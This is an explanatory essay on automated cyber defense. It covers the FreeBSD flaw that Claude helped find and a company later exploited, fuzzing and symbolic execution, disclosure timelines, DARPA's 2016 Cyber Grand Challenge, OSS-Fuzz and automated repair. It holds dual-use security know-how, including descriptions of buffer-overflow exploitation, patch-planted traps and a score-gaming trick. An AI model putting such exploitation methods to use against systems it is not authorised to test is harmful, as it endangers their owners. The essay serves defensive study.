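# Automated Cyber Defense as an Early Test of Machine-Speed Protective AI

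## How a software flaw is found, fixed and exploited

Automated cyber defense uses machines to find and repair software flaws, ideally without a human decision at each step. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to make a program do what its owner forbids, such as giving a stranger control of the computer. An exploit is an input or program that makes use of a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the code that removes the vulnerability. Defenders and attackers search for vulnerabilities with much the same tools, so much depends on who finds one first and how long a patch takes to reach the affected computers.

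People who hope for an "active shield", AI that could protect against dangers as fast as they arise, tend to look to software first. Attacks and repairs both happen inside computers every day and leave dated records, so one can at least partly measure which side is quicker. *CGC*, an account by the US military's research agency DARPA of a 2016 contest between machines, gives the target as finding and patching flaws "within seconds—not the usual months".

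### Seventeen years in FreeBSD

FreeBSD is a free operating system widely used on servers. In November 2008 its developers added code that checks the signatures on messages between computers that share files over a network. One routine copies part of each incoming message into a buffer, a fixed-size stretch of memory that in this case holds 128 bytes. The routine first writes 32 bytes of its own, which leaves 96, and then copies in a field whose length the sender chooses, up to 400 bytes. A field longer than 96 bytes runs past the end of the buffer, by as much as 304 bytes, and overwrites the memory next to it. That memory helps determine which instruction the computer runs next, so an overflow can let an outsider take over the machine.

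The mistake had been in the code for more than 17 years when Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, found it in March 2026 with the company's language model Claude. A suspicion about code is of little use until someone shows that an input can trigger the fault. Wienczkowski notes in *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) that tools which scan source code without running it print so many warnings that developers can spend more time checking them than the defects justify. Carlini therefore sent proofs of vulnerability, which are inputs shown to trigger the flaw, after testing them on a fresh machine. Even so, according to Anthropic's case record, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, he said he was only "like 99% sure", because such an obvious error seemed like something others would have caught.

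The report went to FreeBSD on 19 March, and the project acknowledged it the same day. It then passed to the maintainers, the people responsible for a software project, who in open-source software are often unpaid volunteers. Maintainers start with triage, which means checking whether the flaw is real, whether it is new and how serious it is. Then someone has to write a patch that fixes the flaw without breaking the program. Carlini had proposed a bigger buffer, but the FreeBSD developer who took up the report kept the buffer's size and added a check that the copied data will fit. FreeBSD's *rpcsec_gss* (2026) dates this change to 24 March.

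Two days later, between 01:11 and 01:34 UTC on 26 March, the project added the fix to seven supported branches. The public advisory, FreeBSD (2026), followed at 04:28. It offered no workaround for machines that need the affected module, so their administrators had to install the update and restart. Each administrator chose when to do this, and some may not have done so yet.

An attacker has to learn that the flaw exists, work out how to trigger it, turn the trigger into a reliable exploit, and find machines that still run the old code. Attackers can discover the flaw independently or learn of it from the patch, which points to the faulty lines. On 29 March, three days after the advisory, the security company Calif asked Claude for an exploit and had a working one the same afternoon. Calif's *MAD Bugs* (2026) reports that the process took about eight hours, and that the model worked for about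 four of them. Calif attacked only its own test machine, and it concedes that FreeBSD lacks some protections that would have made the job harder on a modern Linux system.

### How machines search for flaws

Long before language models could read code, the standard automatic method was fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which make it fail. Good fuzzers use the results of earlier inputs to choose new ones. *libFuzzer*, a widely used fuzzer from the LLVM compiler project, records which parts of the code each input reaches, then makes small random changes to its collection of inputs to reach more of the code.

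Much important code sits in libraries, which run only when another program calls them. To fuzz a library, someone must write a harness, a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to one part of the library. If no harness calls a function the way real products do, the fuzzer will not test that use. Attackers once exploited a flaw in FreeType, a common font library that had been heavily fuzzed for years. According to *The WebP 0day*, an analysis by the security company Isosceles, fuzzing would have caught that flaw if the harnesses had reflected how other programs use the library.

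Fuzzing also needs a way to detect failures, because a program that writes one byte past the end of a buffer will often keep running with no visible error. Developers therefore build a test copy of the program with a sanitizer, which stops the program as soon as it misuses memory. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* catches these writes, the use of memory that the program has already freed, and other errors. It typically halves the program's speed, which is easier to accept in testing than in a finished product.

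Some flaws hide behind conditions that random changes almost never satisfy. This small program, adapted from one that Stephens, Grosen and colleagues (2016) used to present *Driller*, their bug-finding tool, shows the difficulty:

```
x = read_number()
if x > 10:
    if x * x == 152399025:
        write_past_end_of_buffer()
```

A fuzzer soon tries a number above 10 and passes the outer test, but then it gets stuck. Only one of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values of a 32-bit number, 12345, reaches the faulty line. The record of code reached doesn't help the fuzzer find that value, because 12344 fails at exactly the same place as 50.

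Symbolic execution handles the same program easily. It treats *x* as an unknown, as in school algebra, and follows both outcomes of every test. The outer test produces one state in which *x* ≤ 10 and another in which *x* > 10. The inner test splits the second state, and one of the resulting states requires both *x* > 10 and *x*² = 152,399,025. A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying such conditions, returns *x* = 12345. That number is a proof of vulnerability when given to the real program as input.

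In symbolic execution, each test on unknown data can double the number of states, so 30 tests in a row can produce more than a billion paths. A loop that examines 2,000 characters one by one overwhelms the method, while a fuzzer can get through it by trying some text. Stephens and colleagues therefore let a fuzzer run until it got stuck, used symbolic execution only to get past the obstacle, and handed the result back to the fuzzer. They tested this on 126 programs from the qualifying round of DARPA's contest. They reported that fuzzing alone crashed 68 programs, symbolic execution alone crashed 16, and the combination crashed 77, a modest gain of nine over fuzzing alone. They acknowledged that code behind a cryptographic hash check remained a problem even for the combination.

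Some later fuzzers can do part of this without a solver. *Fuzzing Symbolic Expressions* (2021) reviews several that track which input bytes reach a comparison and can then copy the expected value into the input. This gets them past a check for a fixed password or file marker, but it would not help with the square above, where the number being compared is different from the number in the input.

Real flaws can be harder to find than any of these examples. In September 2023 Apple reported one in libwebp, a library that decodes WebP images for browsers, phones and much else. Google's public fuzzing service had tested that part of the code extensively but missed the flaw. Triggering it required an image with four valid tables of the largest possible size, followed by a fifth that was invalid in one particular way. A single wrong bit anywhere made the decoder reject the file harmlessly. After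 the fix, Google published a fuzzer for that specific routine, but it also missed the flaw when Isosceles ran it for a while. Isosceles guesses that whoever discovered the flaw did so by patiently reading the code.

### Who learns of it, and when

Attackers were already using the libwebp flaw when Apple reported it. A vulnerability is called a zero-day while no fix is public, and an n-day once a fix is public but not installed everywhere. The FreeBSD flaw went from zero-day to n-day on 26 March 2026. It also received a number in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. FreeBSD assigned CVE-2026-4747 itself, reserving the number on 24 March and publishing the entry with the advisory, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-4747* (2026).

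Publishing a flaw at once helps attackers, but telling only the maintainer may mean waiting indefinitely for a fix. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes only after a fix or an agreed delay, often 90 days. Under its *90+30 policy*, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, waited a further 30 days after the patch so that users could install it. If a vendor patched a flaw on day 83, for example, Project Zero published the details on day 113.

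All this assumes that the flaw will stay secret, and in November 2026 two prolific finders of flaws decided that this was no longer a safe assumption. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would now publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not they had been fixed, and would shorten the limit to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Three days later, Anthropic cut its own limit from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027 (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). The main reason both give is that if one party can find a bug with an AI model, another probably can too, and may not report it.

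Vendors told Project Zero that suddenly shortening the deadline would expose flaws while they were still improving their repair processes, and that some companies might stop trying if they couldn't meet it. Silvanovich therefore shortens it in steps.

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether to withhold technical details after a patch is released. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so a quiet period gives users "a false sense of secrecy", and Project Zero has dropped it. Anthropic still intends to wait, but has shortened the period from 45 days to 30. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* explains that the wait gives people time to install the fix. The FreeBSD case gives some support to Silvanovich's view. Anthropic held back the technical details until 2 June, almost ten weeks after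 the patch, but Calif had its exploit within four days. The case is not conclusive, because Calif also mentions another exploit that someone shared with it privately.

### The exposure window

Five moments matter when comparing defenders with attackers: when defenders find the flaw, when a correct patch exists, when the maintainer releases it, when a given system installs it, and when a working exploit exists. The table below shows when each occurred in the two cases above. It gives the day the flaw was reported instead of the day it was found, which is rarely public.

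| Moment | FreeBSD flaw | libwebp flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders report it | 19 March 2026 | 6 September 2023 |
| Patch exists | 24 March | 7 September |
| Patch released | 26 March | Chrome 11 September, Fedora Linux 15 September, Android later |
| Systems install it | Varies; needs a restart | Varies by product |
| Working exploit exists | Carlini's by 19 March, Calif's on 29 March | Before 6 September |

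A system's exposure window is the time during which a working exploit exists and the system is unpatched. If the exploit appears at time *E* and the system installs the patch at time *I*, the window is *I* − *E*, or zero if the system installs the patch first. For example, a FreeBSD server whose owner installs updates 30 days after release would have been patched on 25 April. Calif's exploit appeared on 29 March, so the server would have been exposed to it for 27 days.

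Suppose FreeBSD had written and released the patch on the day of the report, a week sooner. If people like Calif also start from the patch, their exploit and the owner's update both come a week sooner too, and the window is still 27 days. If attackers need *a* days after the release to build an exploit and the owner takes *d* days to install the patch, the window is *d* − *a*, which doesn't depend on how quickly the flaw was found and fixed. Silvanovich now treats *a* = 0 as a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attackers, which makes the window equal to the owner's delay.

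Finding and fixing a flaw faster reduces exposure to attackers who discovered it themselves. Their exploit exists before the patch does, so a device is exposed from the time of the exploit until its owner installs the patch, and each day saved before release shortens that period by a day. The libwebp fix was quick, with a patch one day after Apple's report and a Chrome update four days after that. Writing the patch faster could not, however, have shortened the time that owners of affected devices then took to install it.

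Many of those owners had no fix to install. Libwebp is the upstream project, which writes the code. Browsers, operating systems and apps are downstream, and each has to replace its own copy on its own release schedule. OSV's *CVE-2023-4863* (2023), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists 90 downstream records for this flaw. Fedora, a version of Linux, closed its ticket on 15 September, according to Red Hat Bugzilla's *CVE-2023-4863* (2023). When Isosceles wrote, the week after Chrome's update, Android had merged the fix into its source code but had not yet issued a bulletin with it. Tim Willis, the head of Project Zero, calls this delay the "upstream patch gap", CyberScoop reported in 2025. A company that runs its software on its own servers can avoid most of the delay, because the same people write the fix and install it.

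The start of the window is the hardest part to date because attackers keep their exploits secret. *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, a model from the disclosure coordination center CERT/CC, leaves out the moment when an exploit first exists, since observers nearly always infer it from a published exploit or a detected attack. Either may come long after the exploit was created, so the actual window is at least as long as one measured from these signs.

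## The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016

DARPA began the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2014, mainly to learn whether a machine could find, prove and patch vulnerabilities in unfamiliar software with no human help. It called such a machine a cyber reasoning system. DARPA also wanted to leave a public recording of automated systems attacking and defending in real time. A contest suited this aim because its organizers can log every exploit, while real attackers hide theirs.

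When DARPA (2016) announced the results, it cited Heartbleed, a flaw that was present in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before a fix came out. By then, it had exposed an estimated half a million secure servers to data theft. Mike Walker, who managed the program, hoped that automation might someday "give the defense a chance at a fair fight".

DARPA based the contest on capture the flag, a game that hackers play at conferences, but had machines play instead of people. Each team runs the same set of programs, patches its own copies and attacks everyone else's. An attacker who breaks in obtains a secret value, the flag, and gives it to the organizers as proof.

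### From 104 teams to seven

Davidson's *A League of Extraordinary Machines* reports that 104 teams started, 28 competed in the qualifying round and seven reached the final. The qualifying round took place on 3 June 2015. Each machine received 131 programs with planted flaws and had 24 hours to return patched versions, along with inputs that crashed the originals.

The scoring favored careful patches over finding many flaws. *House Rules* (2018), by the scoring's designers Price, Zhivich and colleagues, explains that a patched program earned nothing if it failed to block at least one attack prepared by the program's author, or if it needed twice the time or memory of the original. The security company Trail of Bits had a machine that found flaws in 65 programs and rewrote 94, but it came ninth and missed the final. The company's *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) attributes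 the low score to a "fatal flaw".

Shellphish, a group of hackers from the University of California at Santa Barbara, built its machine in two and a half weeks. It qualified even though it crashed only 42 programs and prevented crashes in 49. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to the relatively good performance of the machine's patches.

The qualifying rules also rewarded a trick. At least one successful team's machine replaced any instruction that crashed with a command to quit the program. The program still stopped at that point, but quitting did not count as a crash.

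### The rules of the final

The final took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, records 96 rounds in nine hours and 12 minutes, or just under six minutes a round. Each team had 64 servers with a total of 1,280 processor cores. The people who had built the machines sat on couches near the stage, cut off from the network, and could not restart a machine that failed.

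The organizers released 82 challenges over the day, most of them single programs and some of them groups of programs that worked together. They had written all the software for the contest, so no machine could have analyzed it before. The teams received only binaries, the compiled instructions that a processor runs, without the source code.

The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA built for the contest. Programs use system calls to ask an operating system for services, such as memory or incoming data. DECREE had only seven system calls, compared with more than 300 in Linux, and no file storage. Symbolic execution needs a model of every system call, so this simplicity saved the teams an enormous amount of work. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), the team's own account of the contest, reports that many members consider DECREE the biggest reason the event was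 possible.

A crash alone no longer proved a vulnerability. A machine had to show that it could either crash an opponent's program with chosen values in the processor, which represented taking control of the computer, or read four consecutive bytes from a secret area of memory, which represented data theft.

To install a patch, a machine sent the new binary to the organizers. The program then went offline for one round, during which opponents could download and study the patched version. Price and colleagues intended this delay to reproduce the high cost of downtime in real services and to discourage teams from replacing programs repeatedly.

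### What a patch cost

In each round, a team's score for each challenge was

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and was the lower of two scores, one for whether the program still did its job and one for how much time and memory it used. Slowdowns of up to 5 percent carried no penalty. Security was 2 if no opponent exploited the program in that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation rewarded attack and equaled 1 + *n*/6, where *n* was the number of the six opponents that the team exploited. An idle team therefore earned 200 points per round for a program that nobody exploited and 100 for one that somebody did.

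Suppose a program stays in play for ten rounds and a team has no exploit of its own. The team submits a patch in round 2, loses round 3 to downtime, and runs the patched program from round 4. The patch blocks every attack but slows the program enough to cut availability to 0.9. The table compares this with leaving the program unpatched.

| Rounds | No patch, no attack | No patch, exploited from round 4 | Patch |
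|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 4–10 | 1,400 | 700 | 1,260 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,300 | 1,660 |

The patch gains 360 points if opponents would have exploited the program and loses 340 if they would not. If *p* is the probability of such an attack, patching raises the expected score when 1,660 is greater than 1,300*p* + 2,000(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 49 percent. Whether a machine benefited from patching early therefore depended on its opponents' skill.

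### How the machines found and proved flaws

The three highest-scoring machines were Mayhem, Xandra and Mechanical Phish. According to Team Shellphish, every competitor used the free fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop (AFL). The top three teams combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, but fed one into the other in different ways.

Shellphish's machine, Mechanical Phish, used Driller, which runs symbolic execution when fuzzing gets stuck. To save time, it traced only the inputs that AFL marked as reaching new code. Many programs used random numbers, so they could behave differently on each run even with the same input. This makes fuzzing harder, so the team kept these numbers constant during fuzzing.

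Three more tools then tried to turn the results into exploits. One changed a crashing input a byte at a time to see which bytes controlled the next instruction. A slower one used symbolic execution to calculate suitable inputs. The third looked for programs that leaked secret data without crashing. The machine found exploitable crashes in more than 40 binaries but produced only 15 exploits. Team Shellphish attributed part of the shortfall to a stray line of code that disabled attacks on groups of programs, and part to scheduling faults that it never identified.

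The software company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia built Xandra. It relied heavily on recordings of ordinary network traffic, which the organizers supplied to show how each program was normally used. One copy of the fuzzer AFL filtered thousands of recorded sessions and passed on only those that reached new code. The other fuzzers and Grace, GrammaTech's symbolic execution engine, used these sessions as starting inputs.

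Many recordings failed when replayed, because a program might issue a random login code and require the user to send it back. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge* explains that Xandra looked for text that appeared in both the recorded input and the recorded output but was missing from the program's new output. Xandra then tried replacing that text with parts of the new output until the session got further. The company rates Xandra's attacks as average overall, but says Xandra was very quick when it did find an exploit.

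Mayhem grew out of about a decade of research at Carnegie Mellon University. Its makers at ForAllSecure spent two years extending it for the contest and put much of the effort into symbolic execution, according to the company's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software*. In ForAllSecure's *Open Source Security Podcast EP. 151* (2019), chief executive David Brumley describes fuzzing and symbolic execution as the same loop of guessing an input, running the program, watching what happens and using that to make the next guess.

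### Rewriting a program without its source code

The machines had to patch binaries directly, rather than edit the source code and recompile it as a programmer normally would. Inserting a single instruction into a binary moves everything after it and can break references to the old positions. Mechanical Phish had two ways to avoid this. A detour overwrites a few bytes with a jump to new code stored elsewhere, which runs the added instructions, then the ones the jump displaced, and jumps back. Reassembly takes the whole program apart, identifies which numbers are addresses, adds the new code and rebuilds the program. Detours broke slightly fewer programs, but reassembled programs ran faster, so Mechanical Phish used reassembly first and detours as a fallback.

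Mayhem had a similar pair of methods, which Musca lists in *DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* as hot patching and recompilation. Xandra used a rewriting tool called Zipr.

Much of the new code made flaws harder to exploit without removing them. When a program calls a function, it stores the address to return to afterwards. An overflow like the one in FreeBSD can replace that address with one the attacker chooses. Mechanical Phish scrambled each stored address with a random number and unscrambled it just before use, so an attacker's address would come out as nonsense. Xandra placed a marker byte at the points where functions could legitimately return. Before each protected return, the program checked for the marker and stopped if it was missing.

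Price and colleagues had hoped for patches aimed at particular flaws, and they penalized extra time and memory use partly to discourage general protections. The contest programs were so small that even a modest addition looked like a large slowdown, so the organizers padded each one with a PDF document and a pointless calculation over its contents. Teams learned to remove the padding and use the time and memory they saved for general protections, which undid the deterrent effect of the penalty.

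Xandra could also write patches for specific flaws. Team Shellphish had planned to do the same but never finished, partly because it was short of people and partly because it feared replacing the same program too many times.

Since opponents could download every patched program, some teams set traps in theirs. Mechanical Phish added code that would forever hang QEMU, an emulator often used to analyze programs, and some of its patched programs broke the live display for the audience. Another team planted an obvious overflow that could never occur on the contest's hardware, and several opponents wasted attacks on it. Brumley says Mayhem's patches would have taken over any opponent's machine that ran them in QEMU, but his team removed the trap on the last day, after DARPA clarified the rules.

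Team Shellphish did not dare run its heavier analysis on other teams' patches and knew of no team that did. Price and colleagues found no case of a team exploiting a flaw that another team's patch had introduced by accident. The final therefore gives little evidence on how well machines can attack each other's patches.

### Three policies on patching

Shellphish thought it best to patch a program as soon as someone exploited it, but found such attacks very hard to detect, so it settled on patching everything. In a program's second round, Mechanical Phish submitted a patch unless it had an exploit ready, in which case it waited one round so that the exploit could run first. If the patched program then performed badly, the machine restored the original and did not patch it again. The team had assumed that opponents would exploit about 70 percent of the programs, the share that machines had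 crashed in the qualifying round. In the example above, a 70 percent chance of attack makes the patch worth 150 points on average.

Mayhem was much more selective. After creating a patch, it generated tests to check that the program still worked and weighed the patch's drawbacks against the chance of an attack. Brumley says, for example, that Mayhem would not install a patch that made a program 500 percent slower to close a flaw that nobody seemed likely to exploit. By Team Shellphish's count, Mayhem patched only ten binaries all day.

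It is less clear how Xandra decided when to patch. Davidson, who worked on Xandra, published figures showing that it lost 13,441 points by defending programs that nobody exploited. Taking all 62 of those programs offline for one round each would have lost slightly fewer points. Xandra therefore probably patched most of them in advance, although Team Shellphish guessed that it patched only when it detected an attack. Mayhem lost 477 points by defending unexploited programs, about as many as two unnecessary patches would lose.

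### Results

The table combines the final scores and exploit counts from Team Shellphish with Davidson's estimates of how many points each machine gained or lost by defending itself. "Programs" means the 82 challenges.

| Machine | Final score | Programs it exploited | Its own programs that others exploited | Net points from defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 16 | +8,372 |
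| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 14 | +1,630 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 12 | −12,146 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 15 | −10,429 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 16 | −17,197 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 18 | −10,659 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 17 | −24,690 |

Mechanical Phish exploited the most programs and had the fewest of its own programs exploited, but it finished third. Five of the seven machines would have scored more if they had not defended themselves. Each of the 82 challenges contained a flaw that its authors knew how to exploit, but the machines exploited only 20 of the challenges, or 24 percent. At that rate, the patch in the example loses about 170 points on average.

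Some patches also broke programs or slowed them down. Before the final, Team Shellphish tested its patching on the qualifying programs and found that it broke or badly slowed fewer than 2 percent of them, so the team dropped detailed testing from its machine, Mechanical Phish. In the final, Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 challenges and had to withdraw 17, ten because the program no longer worked and seven because it ran too slowly. A patch in round 39 coincided with a sharp fall in the measured performance of all the other patched programs, and the machine withdrew those patches too. The team estimates that it lost around 17,000 points to downtime after submitting patches, about twice the gap between first and second place.

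Mayhem won by 8,006 points even though it broke down partway through. It captured its last flag in round 49 and was offline for most of the second half. For about the last 30 rounds, it scored almost exactly what an idle machine would have. According to the University of Virginia's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, it ranked sixth of the seven machines in both attack and defense, but first in availability. It built most of its lead in the first half, when it exploited ten programs and seldom took its own offline.

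Team Shellphish later used the game data to calculate how Mechanical Phish would have scored under other policies. If it had attacked as before but never patched, it would have scored 267,065 and come second. If it had patched each program only after launching an exploit against that program, it would have scored 271,506 and won. A machine that connected and then did nothing would have scored 255,678, enough to beat the real Mechanical Phish and take third place, which carried a prize of $750,000.

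These replays assume that the other teams would have behaved the same way. Some may have held back exploits because their opponents had already patched, in which case an idle machine would have done worse than in the replay. Team Shellphish doubts that this happened often, because Mayhem left so many programs unpatched. The scoring was also imprecise. Even before any patches, the organizers' measurements gave Mechanical Phish an average availability of 98.2 percent and the luckiest team 99.9 percent, a difference large enough to have reordered the teams in second through sixth place.

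Inaction did well largely because the attackers were weak. Price and colleagues point out that patching in advance could be the best policy when attackers succeed against most programs, since a team that waits loses points until its patch arrives. The penalty for patching also came partly from the game's rules. The organizers made each patch take a program down for a full round, and Shellphish's policy would have lost fewer points with a shorter interruption. Mechanical Phish's 17 withdrawn patches are stronger evidence that patching has a drawback independent of those rules, since a patch that breaks a program does harm however fast a machine installs it.

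### Mayhem against people

The day after the final, Mayhem entered the capture-the-flag tournament at DEF CON, a hacking conference in the same city, against 14 of the world's best human teams. Walker predicted that any finish other than last "would be shocking". Mayhem came last with 72,047 points. The fourteenth-placed team scored 73,368, and the winners, PPP, scored 113,555. Shellphish's human players came tenth with 78,044.

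The final margin was small, but Davidson judged that human teams beat the machines easily and that the machines missed many vulnerabilities.

### How far the result reached

In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Walker called the event "clear proof of principle" that defense at machine speed was possible. The evidence supports this for the contest's software. Machines found flaws, proved them, and wrote and installed patches for hours without human intervention. The organizers based some challenges on famous flaws and attacks, including Heartbleed and the Slammer worm, and Davidson reports that machines found and patched these in under five minutes.

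Shoshitaishvili and colleagues say that their machine would struggle with real programs as much as the cars in DARPA's first self-driving race, which was held in the desert, would have struggled in a city. ForAllSecure had to adapt Mayhem to Linux and to programs that DARPA had not written, and Brumley said in 2019 that the company had worked on this since about 2017. Mayhem still dealt mostly with memory errors in languages such as C. Finding the underlying cause of a crash also remained difficult, and a maintainer usually needs to know the cause to write a proper fix.

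The contest also required the author of each program to provide a generator that could produce thousands of tests and check the answers, so the organizers could tell at once when a patch had broken something. Brumley found that most companies had no such tests. One prospective customer said it tested its software by installing it on a vehicle and flying it, and Brumley replied that his technology was not right for them.

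Nobody depended on the programs in the final. A patch that broke one lost the machine points, and the machine could restore the original a few minutes later. Each machine also had the authority to replace the only copy it had to protect, so no maintainer could reject a patch and no downstream product had to wait for an update. Brumley's navy customers waited much longer, because their ships received no software updates at sea.

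## Automated testing spreads while people still write the fixes, 2016 to 2023

After the Cyber Grand Challenge, no cyber reasoning system went into general use. Real software was far more complicated than the contest's programs, and its maintainers could reject a patch. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe that most security tools still handle only one stage of the work, and that a complete path from discovery to a tested fix is still uncommon.

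ForAllSecure turned Mayhem into a commercial product and offered it to companies and the US military for testing their own software. Mayhem was easier to use for finding flaws than for fixing them, because most companies lacked the tests needed to check an automatic patch.

Finding flaws automatically did become routine, mostly through a free service that Google launched in 2016.

### How OSS-Fuzz works

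By default, OSS-Fuzz fuzzes widely used open-source projects at least once a day. Each project's developers write the harnesses and build instructions. OSS-Fuzz repeatedly builds the latest code with sanitizers and passes the builds to ClusterFuzz, which spreads fuzzing over many computers.

When an input makes the program fail, ClusterFuzz checks whether the bug is a duplicate. If the bug is new, ClusterFuzz trims the input to the part that triggers the failure, identifies the code changes that introduced the bug, and files a private report. It later runs the same input against newer builds and marks the bug as fixed once the failure stops. The report becomes public 30 days after the fix or 90 days after discovery, whichever comes first.

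*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) shows one such report, for binutils, a set of tools for handling compiled programs. Software handled nearly every step except the fix, which a person wrote. ClusterFuzz reported an arithmetic error on 10 January 2020 and traced it to changes made between 17 and 19 December. About 27 hours after the report, it confirmed that the input no longer caused the failure. The report went public on 10 February.

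By December 2021, more than 500 projects used OSS-Fuzz, which had found over 7,000 vulnerabilities, according to Google (2021). The number of projects reached 1,320 by August 2025 (*Raise or Check?*, 2026). OSS-Fuzz has helped to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs, according to *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026).

Adding projects increases discoveries more reliably than fuzzing the same project for longer. In *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) examined about 1.12 million sessions and found that the detection rate was highest soon after a project joined, because many bugs were already there. Coverage, the amount of code reached, kept rising in later sessions. They also cite a seven-day experiment in which coverage grew only with the logarithm of time, so each further gain took longer than the last.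 But every new project needs harnesses, and *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025) describes writing good ones as tedious and still a major obstacle.

### How quickly people fixed the bugs

Ding and Le Goues studied 23,907 bug reports from 316 projects, dated from May 2016 to October 2020. Among the bugs that developers fixed, the median time from report to confirmed fix was 5.3 days, and 90 percent were fixed within 90 days. When the researchers collected their data, 22 percent of all the bugs had no fix. Many of these were failures that developers could not reliably reproduce from the saved input. Developers left 86 percent of such bugs unfixed, compared with 12 percent of the rest, which suggests that being able to reproduce a bug reliably matters a great deal to the person writing the patch.

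In *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023) found an even faster response in a larger set of 44,102 reports, with a median of two days from detection to the change that fixed the bug. They measured the time to the developer's change, while Ding and Le Goues measured the time until ClusterFuzz confirmed the fix, which can add days if the change takes time to reach the version being fuzzed.

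Keller and colleagues found that the median bug had been in the code for 324 days when it was fixed, and that nearly all of that time passed before detection. Ding and Le Goues, however, found that OSS-Fuzz detected the median bug within five days of its introduction, and Google (2017) said it often caught new flaws within hours. The two studies dated the introduction of bugs differently. Ding and Le Goues used ClusterFuzz's own estimate of when the failure began, while Keller and colleagues traced the faulty lines back through each project's history. Of the bugs Keller and colleagues could trace, 47 percent were older than the project's use of OSS-Fuzz. They could trace only about 8,000 bugs, so the exact median is uncertain.

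These figures include many bugs that an attacker could not use. OSS-Fuzz classed only 21 percent of the reports in the larger study as security-related. The service also misses much of what goes wrong in practice. When Keller and colleagues compared the reports with CVE entries for the same projects, only 9.2 percent matched the type of a publicly recorded vulnerability.

### Patches by trial and error

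Meanwhile, researchers were working on automated program repair. Before language models, a common method was to generate many small changes to a faulty program, run the program's tests on each version, and keep a version that passed. Tests rarely cover everything a program should do, so a patch can pass them without correcting the program. Researchers call this overfitting.

Suppose a program copies a message into a buffer that holds 96 bytes, and never checks the message's length:

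```
store(message):
    copy(message, buffer)
```

The program has two tests. A 10-byte message must arrive intact, and a 400-byte message, which a fuzzer found, must not overflow the buffer. A repair tool might try these four changes:

| Change | 10-byte test | 400-byte test | A 150-byte message, which no test covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the copying instruction | Fails | Passes | No overflow |
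| Reject messages of exactly 400 bytes | Passes | Passes | Overflows |
| Reject messages longer than 200 bytes | Passes | Passes | Overflows |
| Reject messages longer than 96 bytes | Passes | Passes | No overflow |

Three of the changes pass both tests, but two of those leave the flaw in place, and an attacker can still exploit it just by sending a message of a different length.

The odds get worse as the tool tries more changes. Among rules of the form "reject messages longer than *T* bytes", the 390 with *T* from 10 to 399 pass both tests, but only *T* = 96 is correct. The 86 lower values reject valid messages, and the 303 higher values still allow an overflow. A tool that picked one of the passing rules at random would leave the flaw in place 78 percent of the time.

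Fuzzing the patched program would help catch those 303 rules, because a sanitizer can detect the overflow. It would not expose the other 86, because rejecting a valid message does not crash the program. Tests at 96 and 97 bytes would show whether a rule is correct, but anyone who knew to write them would already know the correct fix.

OSS-Fuzz has the same problem because it checks whether a bug is fixed by rerunning only the input that failed. It would accept the rule that rejects messages of exactly 400 bytes, although later fuzzing would probably find another length that triggers the bug and produce a new report. Language models later wrote wrong patches that also passed their tests.

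### SapFix at Facebook

In 2018, Facebook began using SapFix, a tool that wrote bug fixes automatically. The bugs came mainly from Sapienz, a program that automatically tested the company's Android apps before release. According to Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz*, SapFix could fix a crash by undoing all or part of the change that had introduced it. For more complex crashes, it tried templates drawn from engineers' past fixes, and if none fitted, it made small changes to the instruction that crashed.

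SapFix then checked whether each patched version compiled, whether the original crash persisted and whether new crashes appeared. It used tests from both developers and Sapienz. An engineer had to approve a patch before it went into the product.

Sapienz produced hundreds of reports a month, and developers fixed the bugs in about three quarters of them. The SapFix announcement says that engineers had accepted some patches and put them into production, without giving a number or a rate. It therefore shows that automated repair could work inside a large company, but not how often it did.

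Facebook's situation was also unusually favorable. The company owned the code, had extensive tests and could catch many bugs soon after someone introduced them. Undoing a recent change is often reasonable in those conditions. In the FreeBSD case, undoing the change would have removed a security feature that people had relied on for 17 years.

### Log4Shell

In December 2021 a flaw in Log4j, known as Log4Shell, showed how little a quick patch may achieve when software is built into other software. Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record their activity, and volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation. In July 2013 they accepted a feature that let Log4j look up information on other computers when a log message contained a special expression. Because programs routinely log text that strangers send them, an attacker could send an expression pointing to their own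 server, and Log4j would fetch code from that server and run it.

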